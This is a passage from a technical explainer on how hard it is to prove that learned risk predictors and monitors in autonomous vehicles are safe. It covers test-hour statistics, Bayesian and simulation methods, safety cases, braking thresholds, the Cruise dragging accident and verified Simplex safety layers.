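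A less detailed log might contain only the total number of failures, four. Salako and Muhammad show that engineers can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they use it in a way that seems cautious.

### Three million hours

Engineers need 299 independent dangerous events without a miss to show, by the binomial limit, that a predictor's miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. If such an event happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, they need about 3 million hours. Driving that long would take one shuttle 340 years, running day and night, and a fleet of 100 would take 3.4 years. Showing the same miss rate for each of 16 combinations of conditions would take 48 million hours, even if dangerous events were spread evenly across them.

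If the predictor misses one event, the requirement rises to 473 events, and after two misses it rises to 628. Even a predictor that meets the claim can easily fail the test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, a predictor has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 events without a miss. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A predictor therefore has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. The false-alarm rate is far easier to measure, because a shuttle meets harmless pedestrians all day.

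The problem is older than machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for a single failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. The shuttle's predictor must miss less than one danger per million hours. That requirement is ten thousand times less demanding, but a small test fleet still could not run for enough hours to verify it.

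Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for whole vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles without one would show that automated vehicles do no worse on those measures.

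Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a spotless record says about the future. For someone with no prior belief about the failure rate, the probability that a system runs for a further time t without failing, after a time t₀ without failures, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A predictor that has run for 3 million hours without missing a danger has only a 50% chance of running another 3 million without missing one, but a 91% chance of running another 300,000. Engineers can therefore extrapolate from a test to a much shorter period of use, but not to a much longer one.

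Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. The common faults showed up early, and the rare ones that remained took longer and longer to find.

### Adding what engineers already believe

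None of these calculations uses evidence about the system from before the test. Bayesian inference can include such evidence, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible miss rates, which engineers can rarely justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The engineers state only how confident they are that the system meets a design goal. The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

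Suppose engineers are confident to degree θ that the miss rate is at or below a goal ε, and want to claim that it is at most a less demanding value p. In the least favourable case, a predictor that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that doesn't has a miss rate just above p. These two are the hardest to tell apart by testing. After n dangerous events without a miss, the confidence in the claim is at least

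θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a goal of 0.1% and a claim of 1%, the number of events needed to reach 95% confidence is:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Dangerous events needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the test shrinks from 299 events to 83. With 50%, it is longer than the ordinary test. (Unlike the confidence level of an ordinary test, the 95% here is the probability that the claim is true, given what the engineers believed beforehand.)

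The saving depends on the 90%, so the engineers have to justify that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the verification of simple safety subsystems, and how often similar systems met their goals. The last of these is a weak source for learned predictors. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no knowledge of a method's reliability, and then sees it succeed in all of n projects, should expect it to succeed in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. Each of the eight earlier predictors would have needed a proven miss rate of at most 0.1%, and proving that for just one at 95% confidence takes 2,995 dangerous events without a miss.

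The result is also sensitive to a single miss. The method requires the engineers to set the lowest miss rate they consider plausible. If they set it at 0.001%, one miss among the 83 events cuts their confidence from 95% to about 2%. This is because, after a miss, the least favourable assumption is that a predictor meeting the goal would almost never miss, which makes the miss strong evidence that this predictor does not meet it.

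The calculation also assumes that events are independent, but 83 pedestrians at one junction on one afternoon would not be. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative inference to tests in which one failure changes the probability of the next. One of the researchers who reanalysed Kalra and Paddock's question conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, that strong claims remain hard to prove. The researcher wrote that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on how much confidence engineers could justify beforehand.

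### Making danger common in a simulator

Butler and Finelli mention that extremely high reliability can be tested in one kind of system, which receives inputs rarely in use but can be run quickly in tests. If such a system gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 16 days instead of a million years. Dangerous encounters are also rare inputs that can be tested quickly. If each takes ten seconds to simulate, 299 of them take 50 minutes.

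To turn simulated results into a rate for the road, engineers use importance sampling. They simulate rare situations more often than they occur and then correct for this with the same kind of weights that adapt a conformal threshold to a new mix of inputs:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ wᵢMᵢ

Here N is the number of simulated encounters, and Mᵢ is 1 if encounter i ended in a missed danger and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the frequency of encounter i's situation on the road divided by its frequency in the simulator. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle in one real encounter in 10,000, and the engineers make this happen in half of the simulated ones. Each of these simulated encounters has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the predictor misses 50 of the 5,000 step-outs in 10,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one missed danger per million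 encounters. At the real frequency, the engineers would have had to simulate 50 million encounters to see 50 misses.

This treats all step-outs alike. Suppose 20% of real step-outs happen from behind a parked car, but only 2% of the simulated ones do. Suppose also that 10 of the 50 misses were among the 100 pedestrians hidden by a car, and 40 were among the 4,900 others. The simulated miss rate is 1%, but on the road it would be 0.2 × 10/100 + 0.8 × 40/4,900, or about 2.7%. Three-quarters of that figure comes from only 10 misses, so it is much less precise than the total of 50 misses would suggest. The estimate also leaves out any kind of step-out that the programmers never thought of, however common it is on the road.

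The weights correct how often each danger occurs, but not how it looks or unfolds. If simulated pedestrians always pause at the kerb before stepping out, and real ones often don't, a predictor might miss 1% of simulated step-outs and 5% of real ones. Running more simulations would make the engineers more confident in the 1% figure without bringing it closer to 5%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it feasible to test a complete system enough when engineers have high confidence in a realistic simulation, but warns that automated vehicles meet an unusually wide variety of environments.

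Checking directly whether the simulated dangers resemble real ones also requires many real dangers. If the engineers have recordings of 20 real dangers and the predictor caught them all, the upper limit on its real miss rate is still 14%. A predictor that misses 5% of real dangers would have a 36% chance of catching all 20. To confirm the simulated 1% miss rate from real dangers alone, the engineers would need recordings of 299, which is the number they used simulation to avoid collecting.

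Engineers can compare parts of the simulation with reality, such as radar noise in heavy rain or the scores the predictor gives to ordinary pedestrians. They can also get real sensor readings from dummies on a test track, although they still decide how the dummies move. These checks can expose a bad simulator, but they may not reveal a difference from reality that appears only in dangerous encounters. A miss rate from simulation is therefore less reliable than its narrow statistical margin suggests.

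### Proving the part that doesn't need testing

Engineers can also reduce testing by dividing the problem into parts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines mathematical proofs, simulation tests and suppliers' guarantees. The paper's example is an automatic emergency brake that measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee.

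The brake uses the median of the distances from the radar, laser and camera. Suppose the true distance is 30 metres, the radar reads 30.4 and the laser reads 29.7. The median then lies between 29.7 and 30.4, whatever the camera reads. The engineers can therefore prove that the median is accurate whenever the radar and laser guarantees both apply, and they don't need to test it in those conditions. In rain, the laser might read 60 while the camera reads 80. The median is then 60, and the car brakes too late.

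The engineers write a contract for each component that states what the component must deliver and under what assumptions. The sensors must measure distance within a set error, the controller must brake fully below a certain distance, and the brakes must then slow the car at a certain rate. The engineers may also have to supply a machine-checked proof that these contracts together prevent a collision. They use simulation to test the conditions the proof leaves out.

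Suppose both sensor guarantees apply in 80% of simulated drives, and 299 failure-free simulations of the other 20% put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate there. The overall limit is then 0.2 × 1%, or 0.2%. Testing the whole system would take 1,497 failure-free simulations to reach the same limit. Vin and colleagues also report that dividing the problem gave stronger guarantees for the same amount of computing in two case studies, one on emergency braking and one on a drone.

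The extra assumption is that the suppliers' guarantees are true. If the distance were wrong in 0.5% of the drives that the proof covers, and each error led to a failure, the overall limit would be 0.6% instead of 0.2%. The method also depends on the simulated environment for everything it doesn't prove. The proof works in clear weather only because two conventional sensors outvote the learned camera system, so it provides no evidence about that system. If a learned risk predictor had no conventional sensors to outvote it, engineers would have to test almost everything.

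### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the predictor runs on live data from real vehicles, and engineers record its alarms without letting them affect the driving. This tests the predictor with real pedestrians, weather and sensor noise. If it misses a danger, the miss causes no harm because a human driver or an older system is in control.

Shadow mode makes testing safer and cheaper but doesn't make dangerous events more frequent. If a bus company ran the predictor in 1,000 ordinary buses for eight hours a day, it would take a little over a year to collect 299 dangerous events. The engineers would also have to assume that bus drivers meet the same dangers as the shuttle will. A driver who slows down as soon as a child appears may avoid encounters that the shuttle would get into.

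When a driver brakes, the engineers also have to work out what would have happened otherwise, just as they do when a shuttle brakes itself. Salako and Muhammad call the resulting label counterfactual. They cite a study of public-road driving that simulated the vehicle's path without the braking and, where necessary, the reactions of other road users. Such a reconstruction depends on its model, which brings back some of the uncertainty of simulation. Drivers usually brake in dangerous encounters, so most of the important labels will be counterfactual.

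Misses also go uncounted if vehicles save data only when the predictor raises an alarm, because every recording then contains an alarm and the miss rate appears to be zero. Salako and Muhammad describe a large American trial of connected vehicles in which equipment recorded continuously, ten times a second and with video, so analysts could later find moments when an alert should have sounded but didn't.

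### Pedestrians in fog

*CUBICS* proposes a way to use such data separately for each condition. It studies a detector, the kind of component that tells a risk predictor where pedestrians are. The researchers tested a current object-detection network on labelled photographs of driving scenes from a public collection, grouped by weather and time of day. Recall is the share of people in the photographs that the network found, so one minus recall is its miss rate.

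| Conditions | People found | People missed | Recall | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.227 | 0.250 |

The network performs poorly in fog at dawn or dusk, but this hardly affects its pooled recall of 0.653, because only 22 of the 24,650 people counted were in those conditions. The pooled figure looks very precise because it is based on so many people.

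The last column comes from a Bayesian update:

estimate = (r + aW) / (r + s + W)

Here r is the number of people found and s the number missed. The prior a is the recall engineers assume before they have data, and W is the weight of that assumption, measured in cases. The researchers set a to 0.5 and W to 2, which amounts to adding one person found and one person missed. For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 0.25. Each new case changes r or s, and therefore the estimate. The method also gives an uncertainty, W/(r + s + W), which is 0.083 for the fog and 0.0005 for a clear day.

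Engineers can use the separate estimates for each condition to recalculate overall recall for the place where they plan to use the detector. In the test photographs, fog at dawn or dusk accounted for 0.09% of the people. If it accounts for 10% on the shuttle's route, and the other conditions keep their relative shares, overall recall becomes 0.9 × 0.654 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.61, where 0.654 is the combined recall in the other conditions and 0.25 is the recall in fog. The average falls by only four points, but the detector still has a 75% chance of missing a pedestrian in the fog in a given photograph. The separate estimate for fog is therefore much more useful than either average for deciding whether the shuttle should run on a foggy morning.

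The method is less useful when data are scarce, because the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. In fog, the prior of 0.5 raised the estimated recall only from 0.227 to 0.25, and a prior of 0.9 would raise it to 0.283. The photographs contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, but the estimated recall for such trucks is still 0.33 and would be 0.6 with a prior of 0.9. A condition with no data gets an estimate of 0.5, twice the estimate for fog, where the detector failed 17 times. The method reports high uncertainty in these cases, but a planner that used only the estimate would choose the untested condition over fog.

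For a safety decision, engineers should instead use a cautious lower limit on recall. With 5 of 22 people found, the binomial lower limit at 95% confidence is 0.09, and for the single truck it is zero. Even the 0.09 assumes 22 independent cases, which may be wrong because several of those people may have been in the same photograph.

Mislabelled weather does more damage. When *CUBICS* deliberately moved clear-day cases into the fog group, the estimate for fog rose. Its formula implies that if 1% of the clear-day cases are mislabelled as fog, about 28 people found and 15 missed enter the fog group, and the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.51. The reported uncertainty drops from 0.083 to 0.03, because the method counts the mislabelled cases as additional evidence. *CUBICS* concludes that mislabelling mainly makes the separate estimates less useful and doesn't make them overconfident, but its own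 formula gives an overconfident estimate for a condition with only 22 cases.

When the weather is uncertain, the method splits each result between the possible conditions according to their probabilities. If a vehicle's software considers fog 80% likely and clear weather 20% likely, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 to the misses in fog and 0.2 to the misses in clear weather. This ignores that a miss makes fog more likely. Suppose the software reports the same 80% for many pictures, 80% of them are in fact foggy, and the true recall is 0.25 in fog and 0.65 in clear weather. The recall over all these pictures is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.33. As the system collects more pictures, its recall estimates for fog and clear weather both approach 0.33 instead of their true values. Both of the paper's experiments treated the weather as known, so neither tested this rule.

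The counts also give a distant pedestrian half hidden by a lorry the same weight as one directly in front of the car, although missing the second is far more dangerous. The share of endangered pedestrians that the detector finds could therefore be higher or lower than 0.653.

### The safety case and what voids it

Engineers present evidence of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a safety case as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The main claim for the shuttle might be that it is acceptably safe on one route in daylight. A narrower supporting claim might be that the predictor misses less than 1% of dangerous encounters there.

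The engineers might support the narrower claim with 2,000 simulated step-outs, 60 real dangers recorded in shadow mode, and a comparison of simulated and real sensor noise. They also have to state the assumptions that connect this evidence to the route, for example that the simulated pedestrians behave like those in the 60 recordings and that the mix of weather in the test matches a year of local records. A reviewer can then dispute each assumption, and an operator can check it later.

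Some later findings would void the narrower claim even if the predictor never changed. The bus company might extend the route past a school, or analysts might discover that the recording equipment had saved only encounters with an alarm. If pedestrians get used to the shuttle and start stepping out without looking, the simulation and the recordings no longer describe their behavior. A miss in operation doesn't necessarily disprove a claim of 1%, but under a conservative Bayesian argument like the one above, it can remove most of the confidence in that claim.

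A model update voids the claim immediately, because the evidence comes from the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software as the claim. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault could make the system. If the engineers were 95% confident in the old version and are 90% sure that the new one is no worse, they can count on only 85% confidence in the new one until they test it. Lee and colleagues, who write mainly about generative AI, add that an outside supplier may update a model without the owner's control, in which case the safety case can lapse without anyone at the company noticing.

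Contracts between components, as in *ScenicProver*, limit how much work the engineers have to repeat. If they replace only the predictor, the evidence about the brakes still holds. The operator can also deploy a new version in stages, starting with a few vehicles, where an undetected fault can do limited harm, and adding more as the record of safe operation grows. Salako and Muhammad describe work that ties staged deployment to conservative inference.

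Retesting a predictor can also be quicker than retesting a driving planner. Recordings made in shadow mode don't depend on the predictor's output, so engineers can run a new version on all the old dangerous encounters within hours. The results lose their value if the shuttle gets different cameras or if the engineers trained the new version on the same recordings. They also become less reliable as the team reuses the recordings. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 299 recorded dangers. If each version has a true miss rate of 1% and the versions make their mistakes independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will miss none of the dangers. The team therefore needs a separate set of dangerous encounters to test the version it finally chooses.

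## From risk score to action

How much harm a wrong risk score causes depends on how the system uses it. If the score misses a danger but another safeguard stops the shuttle, the error does no harm. A false alarm can injure someone if the shuttle responds in the wrong way.

### When braking is worth its cost

Suppose that braking costs C, which covers the delay and the passengers' discomfort, and that it prevents a loss of L if the danger is real. When the probability of harm is p, carrying on costs pL on average, while braking costs C every time. Braking is therefore the better choice when

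p > C / L

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the shuttle should brake at any risk above 0.001. The loss, L, includes only the harm that braking prevents. If the shuttle is too close to stop and braking would only reduce the harm from 1,000 to 500, L is 500 and the threshold rises to 0.002.

With a threshold this low, the system can be worth having even though nearly all its alarms will be false. The predictor in an earlier example caught 9 of the 10 dangerous windows in 100,000 and raised about 1,000 false alarms. At these costs, stopping for every alarm costs about 1,009 and prevents a loss of 9,000. But the score has to be accurate near 0.001, where large relative errors hardly affect the usual measures of calibration. If the predictor returns 0.0005 when the true risk is 0.005, the shuttle doesn't stop, which saves 1 but carries an expected loss of 5.

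If a risk score is not a probability, engineers can choose a threshold by counting errors on recorded cases. With its lower threshold, the robot failure detector in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* caught 22 more failures but raised 108 more false alarms. Those 130 extra stops are worthwhile if a missed failure is more than about six times as bad as a stop, provided failures are as common in use as in the test.

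Most systems can also do something milder than brake hard. Suppose that slowing gently costs 0.1 and prevents half of the loss, while braking hard costs 1 and prevents all of it. Slowing is better than carrying on when p exceeds 0.1/500, or 0.0002. Braking hard is better than slowing only when 0.1 + 500p exceeds 1, that is, when p exceeds 0.0018. The shuttle should slow down and wait for more information when p is between these two values.

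Acting on a risk score can itself cause injuries. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, mention that other drivers often rear-end some automated vehicles that brake hard during road tests. If one hard stop in 2,000 causes an injury with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from acting, C, rises from 1 to 1.5, and the threshold rises with it. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes reporting a monitor's safety gain separately from the loss of availability it causes. The safety gain compares the system with and without the monitor, and it is negative if the monitor's interventions do more harm than they prevent. Somebody still has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid an injury, because no predictor can learn that from driving data.

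### Acting in time

The formula compares braking now with not braking at all, but a shuttle can often wait for another camera image. Suppose the risk is 0.002, so that braking now has a loss of 1 and carrying on has an expected loss of 2. In half a second, the camera will show either that the pedestrian is standing still (nine times in ten), which makes the risk zero, or that she is leaning forward, which makes it 0.02. If the shuttle waits and brakes only in the second case, the expected loss is 0.1, a tenth of the loss from braking at once, as long as braking still works half a second later.

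How late an intervention can start and still work depends on the fallback. A car at town speeds needs almost two seconds to brake to a stop, and Terrosi and colleagues allowed two seconds in their simulations.

Other systems need far more warning. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) tested monitors for an artificial pancreas, a device that adjusts insulin doses to a patient's blood sugar. A monitor that checked only the average forecast gave 0.6 minutes' warning of dangerously low blood sugar, while one that accounted for the forecast's uncertainty gave 23.9 minutes. For high blood sugar, the warning time rose from 1.9 to 22.2 minutes.

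Insulin that the device has already injected keeps working for hours, so half a minute's warning is of little use. The earlier alarms were also more accurate. The F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, rose from 0.54 to 0.96 for low blood sugar and from 0.56 to 0.63 for high. However, the average warning time of 24 minutes can include some alarms that came too late. Engineers need to know the share of hazards for which the alarm came in time to act.

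### Adding caution and removing it

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that runs alongside a learned component, receives the same inputs and predicts how risky the component's output is. If the risk is significant, the system can switch to a fallback or restrict what it does. A monitor used this way can only make the system more cautious, so when it misses a danger, the system behaves as it would have without the monitor.

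Dynamic risk management usually aims to improve performance as well. The shuttle gets through a crowded street faster only if a low score lets it drive faster or closer to people than its old rule allowed.

The same predictor can make a shuttle safer when it adds protection and more dangerous when it is used to relax existing protection. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 10 of every 100,000 encounters, and the predictor misses one in ten of these. A shuttle with no other protection would hit all 10 people, and adding the predictor would prevent nine of those collisions. A shuttle that always crawls past pedestrians would hit nobody, but if it sped up whenever the risk score was low, it would hit the one person the predictor missed. To keep such collisions below one per million encounters, the predictor would have to miss fewer than 1% of the people who step out.

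Engineers who want to relax a margin should compare the threshold with an upper limit on the risk rather than the best estimate. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out under certain conditions, they need 2,995 independent encounters in which nobody did. A shuttle could collect that many ordinary encounters on a busy route, but could hardly do so at night in the rain. The shuttle should also return to crawling speed whenever the predictor fails or conditions leave its operating domain.

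A predictor introduced to add caution can later lead to less of it, even if the software never changes. If the bus company sees how well the alarms work and raises the shuttle's normal speed, the safety of people at the kerb will depend on a score that was previously only a backup, and the original safety case doesn't cover that use.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

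The woman was crossing against the signal. While she walked through the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 kilometres per hour because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but oncoming traffic blocked her way in the next lane, where a human driver hit her, and she ended up back in front of the taxi. The correct prediction had made the taxi drive less cautiously, so it was going faster when the unexpected collision happened.

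She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead. If the taxi had braked at that moment, it would not have hit her. Its software predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact, 0.37 seconds too late, and then sent the command to brake. The taxi hit her at 30 kilometres per hour and stopped with her underneath.

The taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over and dragged the trapped woman about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It stopped when its software detected a slipping wheel, but the software had not detected that a person was trapped. Without the wheel-slip check, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres.

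The taxi's fallback was to pull over. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm, traced this manoeuvre to the side-impact classification. The manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state. Koopman points out that the document defining this term doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging.

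Waiting would also have had a drawback, because a stopped taxi blocks traffic. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier stranded vehicles influenced the design. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the taxi should have moved only if the probability of someone being underneath was below 0.001. Its software had treated the object ahead as a possible pedestrian when it braked, so there was no basis for a probability that low.

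One accident doesn't show how often pulling over does harm, and pulling over may be the safer choice after most minor collisions. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its vehicles in more than five million miles, so ordinary driving would have been a very slow way to find the fault. The technical part of the investigation is heavily redacted, and Koopman recommends assuming it shows the company in the best possible light.

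### A last layer that engineers can verify

If neither the learned driving function nor the risk predictor is reliable enough alone, engineers can add a simpler safeguard behind them, like the last layer in Schneider and colleagues' scheme, which is responsible for safety. Ideally, the outer layers work well enough that the system never needs the safeguard. For example, a risk predictor might slow the shuttle for a distracted pedestrian, while a conventional emergency brake stops it for anything in its path. The predictor can then safely raise the speed only as long as the emergency brake can still stop the shuttle in time.

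Such a layer can remove much of the learned component's intended benefit. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a seminar at which safety experts discussed this problem. The experts considered conventional safeguards a way to gain confidence but warned that they significantly reduce the benefit of a trained system's ability to generalise. They also thought that safeguards suited to a factory would be hard to adapt to more open environments.

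Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to recover some of the lost performance. Their design builds on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one brings the system close to danger. An earlier version, Perception Simplex, checks a car's learned obstacle detector with a geometric method based on lidar. This method provably detects an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

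y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the method would detect every obstacle at least half a metre high within 20 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 14 metres per second, which would then be its highest safe speed.

Perception Simplex can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use lane markings detected by the learned driving system. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

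A learned output can undermine the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues worked out which outputs the layer may use. They drew the software as a graph in which arrows show how a fault can spread. The safety layer may use a function's output if no path of arrows connects that function to the obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition in their graph. A processing step that feeds the detector does not, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer meant to catch the detector's errors. They also exclude functions that depend on the detector's output, since analysing them would require a different model. The proof therefore does not cover a risk predictor that works from the detector's list of road users.

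They proved that if only the obstacle detector fails, Synergistic Simplex is as safe as Perception Simplex. If lane detection fails as well, it can be less safe. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes a failure directly, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does so when nothing stops it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of a failure is then

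- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer

With invented values of 0.2 for f₁ and 0.5 for the other two, these come to 20%, 40% and 60%. The extra risk depends on f₃ and on how often both functions fail together, though Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. In their experiment, both functions were part of one driving model and used the same camera and lidar data. A fault in that data could affect both, even though no arrow leads from one function to the other.

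The design was tested in simulation by making the driving system overlook a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer, and in none with either Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex. With the obstacle beside the lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed only one of ten routes, while Synergistic Simplex completed seven. In a separate test, the safety layer gave a different planner the overlooked obstacle's position and let it try again before stopping the car. That planner completed 29 of 39 routes.

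Ten runs are too few to show that crashes are rare, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The proof assumes that sensors work and obstacles stand still (or, as Bansal and colleagues add, move away from the car). It would not have covered the pedestrian in San Francisco, and it doesn't cover anyone who steps out in front of the shuttle.

### Failures that coincide

Multiplying a planner's failure rate by a risk predictor's miss rate gives the rate of unnoticed mistakes only if the two fail independently. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the predictor misses 1% of dangers. If their failures are independent, a mistake goes unnoticed once in a million hours. But if the predictor misses 30% of the planner's mistakes, one goes unnoticed about every 33,000 hours, which is 30 times as often.

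Fog alone could explain such a gap. Suppose the predictor misses half of all dangers in fog and 0.5% of the others, and only 1% of dangers occur in fog. Its overall miss rate is then 1%. If 60% of the planner's mistakes happen in fog, the predictor misses 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.005 of them, or about 30%. Testing each component separately could correctly measure the predictor's 1% miss rate and the planner's one mistake per 10,000 hours without revealing that the predictor misses so many of the planner's mistakes.

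To find where the predictor's mistakes overlap with the planner's, engineers have to test the predictor on situations the planner gets wrong. These are as rare here as the dangerous events in the earlier road-test example, so engineers again have to choose between millions of hours of driving and a simulator. Using different sensors for the two components should reduce the overlap. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn against claiming that components are diverse without proof that they differ enough, and they list identifying common causes among the problems that need more research.

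### When a better driver makes the monitor worse

A correctly measured miss rate can become wrong when engineers improve the driving system. Terrosi and colleagues showed this with a simulated car. A neural network learned to drive it, and a conventional monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed each run with the monitor active to see which crashes it would have prevented.

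The monitor itself never changed. This table compares the second version of the network with the fifth:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
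| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version drove better at every traffic level, but the car's crash rate with the monitor, averaged over the four levels, rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. If the monitor had kept preventing the same share of crashes, the rate would have fallen to 0.107.

Some of this happens because training removes the easy mistakes first. Suppose a network causes 80 easy crashes, of which the monitor prevents 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it prevents 20%. The monitor prevents 76 of the 100, and 24 remain. If training eliminates 60 easy crashes, the monitor prevents only 55% of the rest, but the car is safer because only 18 crashes remain. The car becomes more dangerous only if training also creates new hard crashes. If the trained network causes 10 easy crashes and 30 hard ones, the monitor fails to prevent 25 of the 40, one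 more than before training.

Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. At the end of training, their car was still crashing every few kilometres, which no real product would do. They trained the network only once, and in their replays the monitor's braking could not cause accidents. Every version was still safer with the monitor than without it.

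A planner update could degrade a learned predictor more than this hand-written monitor if the predictor was trained on the old planner's mistakes. With either kind of monitor, engineers cannot measure the miss rate once and reuse it after every update. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to retest the whole system each time the learned part changes, which takes far more work than testing the parts separately.

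### What standards and law allow

Safety standards make it hard to give a learned component sole responsibility for preventing serious harm. Under conventional practice, developers must provide more evidence of safety when a failure would have more severe consequences. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers can currently support a learned component only with test results, because there is no established framework for arguing that a sound development process made it safe. In their account, this limits learned components to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept.

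Bansal and colleagues interpret ISO 26262 and DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, as forbidding a safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs. They use their proof to argue for an exception under stated conditions. A manufacturer would still have to persuade an assessor that those conditions hold on the road.

Other standards deal more directly with automated systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when no part has broken. The Cruise accident fits, since the technical investigation found no hardware or software fault. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that the standard still doesn't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 provides a framework for evaluating the safety of a whole autonomous system, including its hardware and software.

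Schneider and colleagues describe two sets of European Union rules. New machinery legislation covers autonomous mobile machines but not road vehicles, which have separate rules, while the AI Act applies across industries. These laws state their safety requirements in general terms and leave the details to technical standards. If a manufacturer follows a standard harmonised with a law, its product is presumed to comply with that law. When Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2024, the harmonised standards for the AI Act were still being developed.

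## Hospital early-warning scores in use

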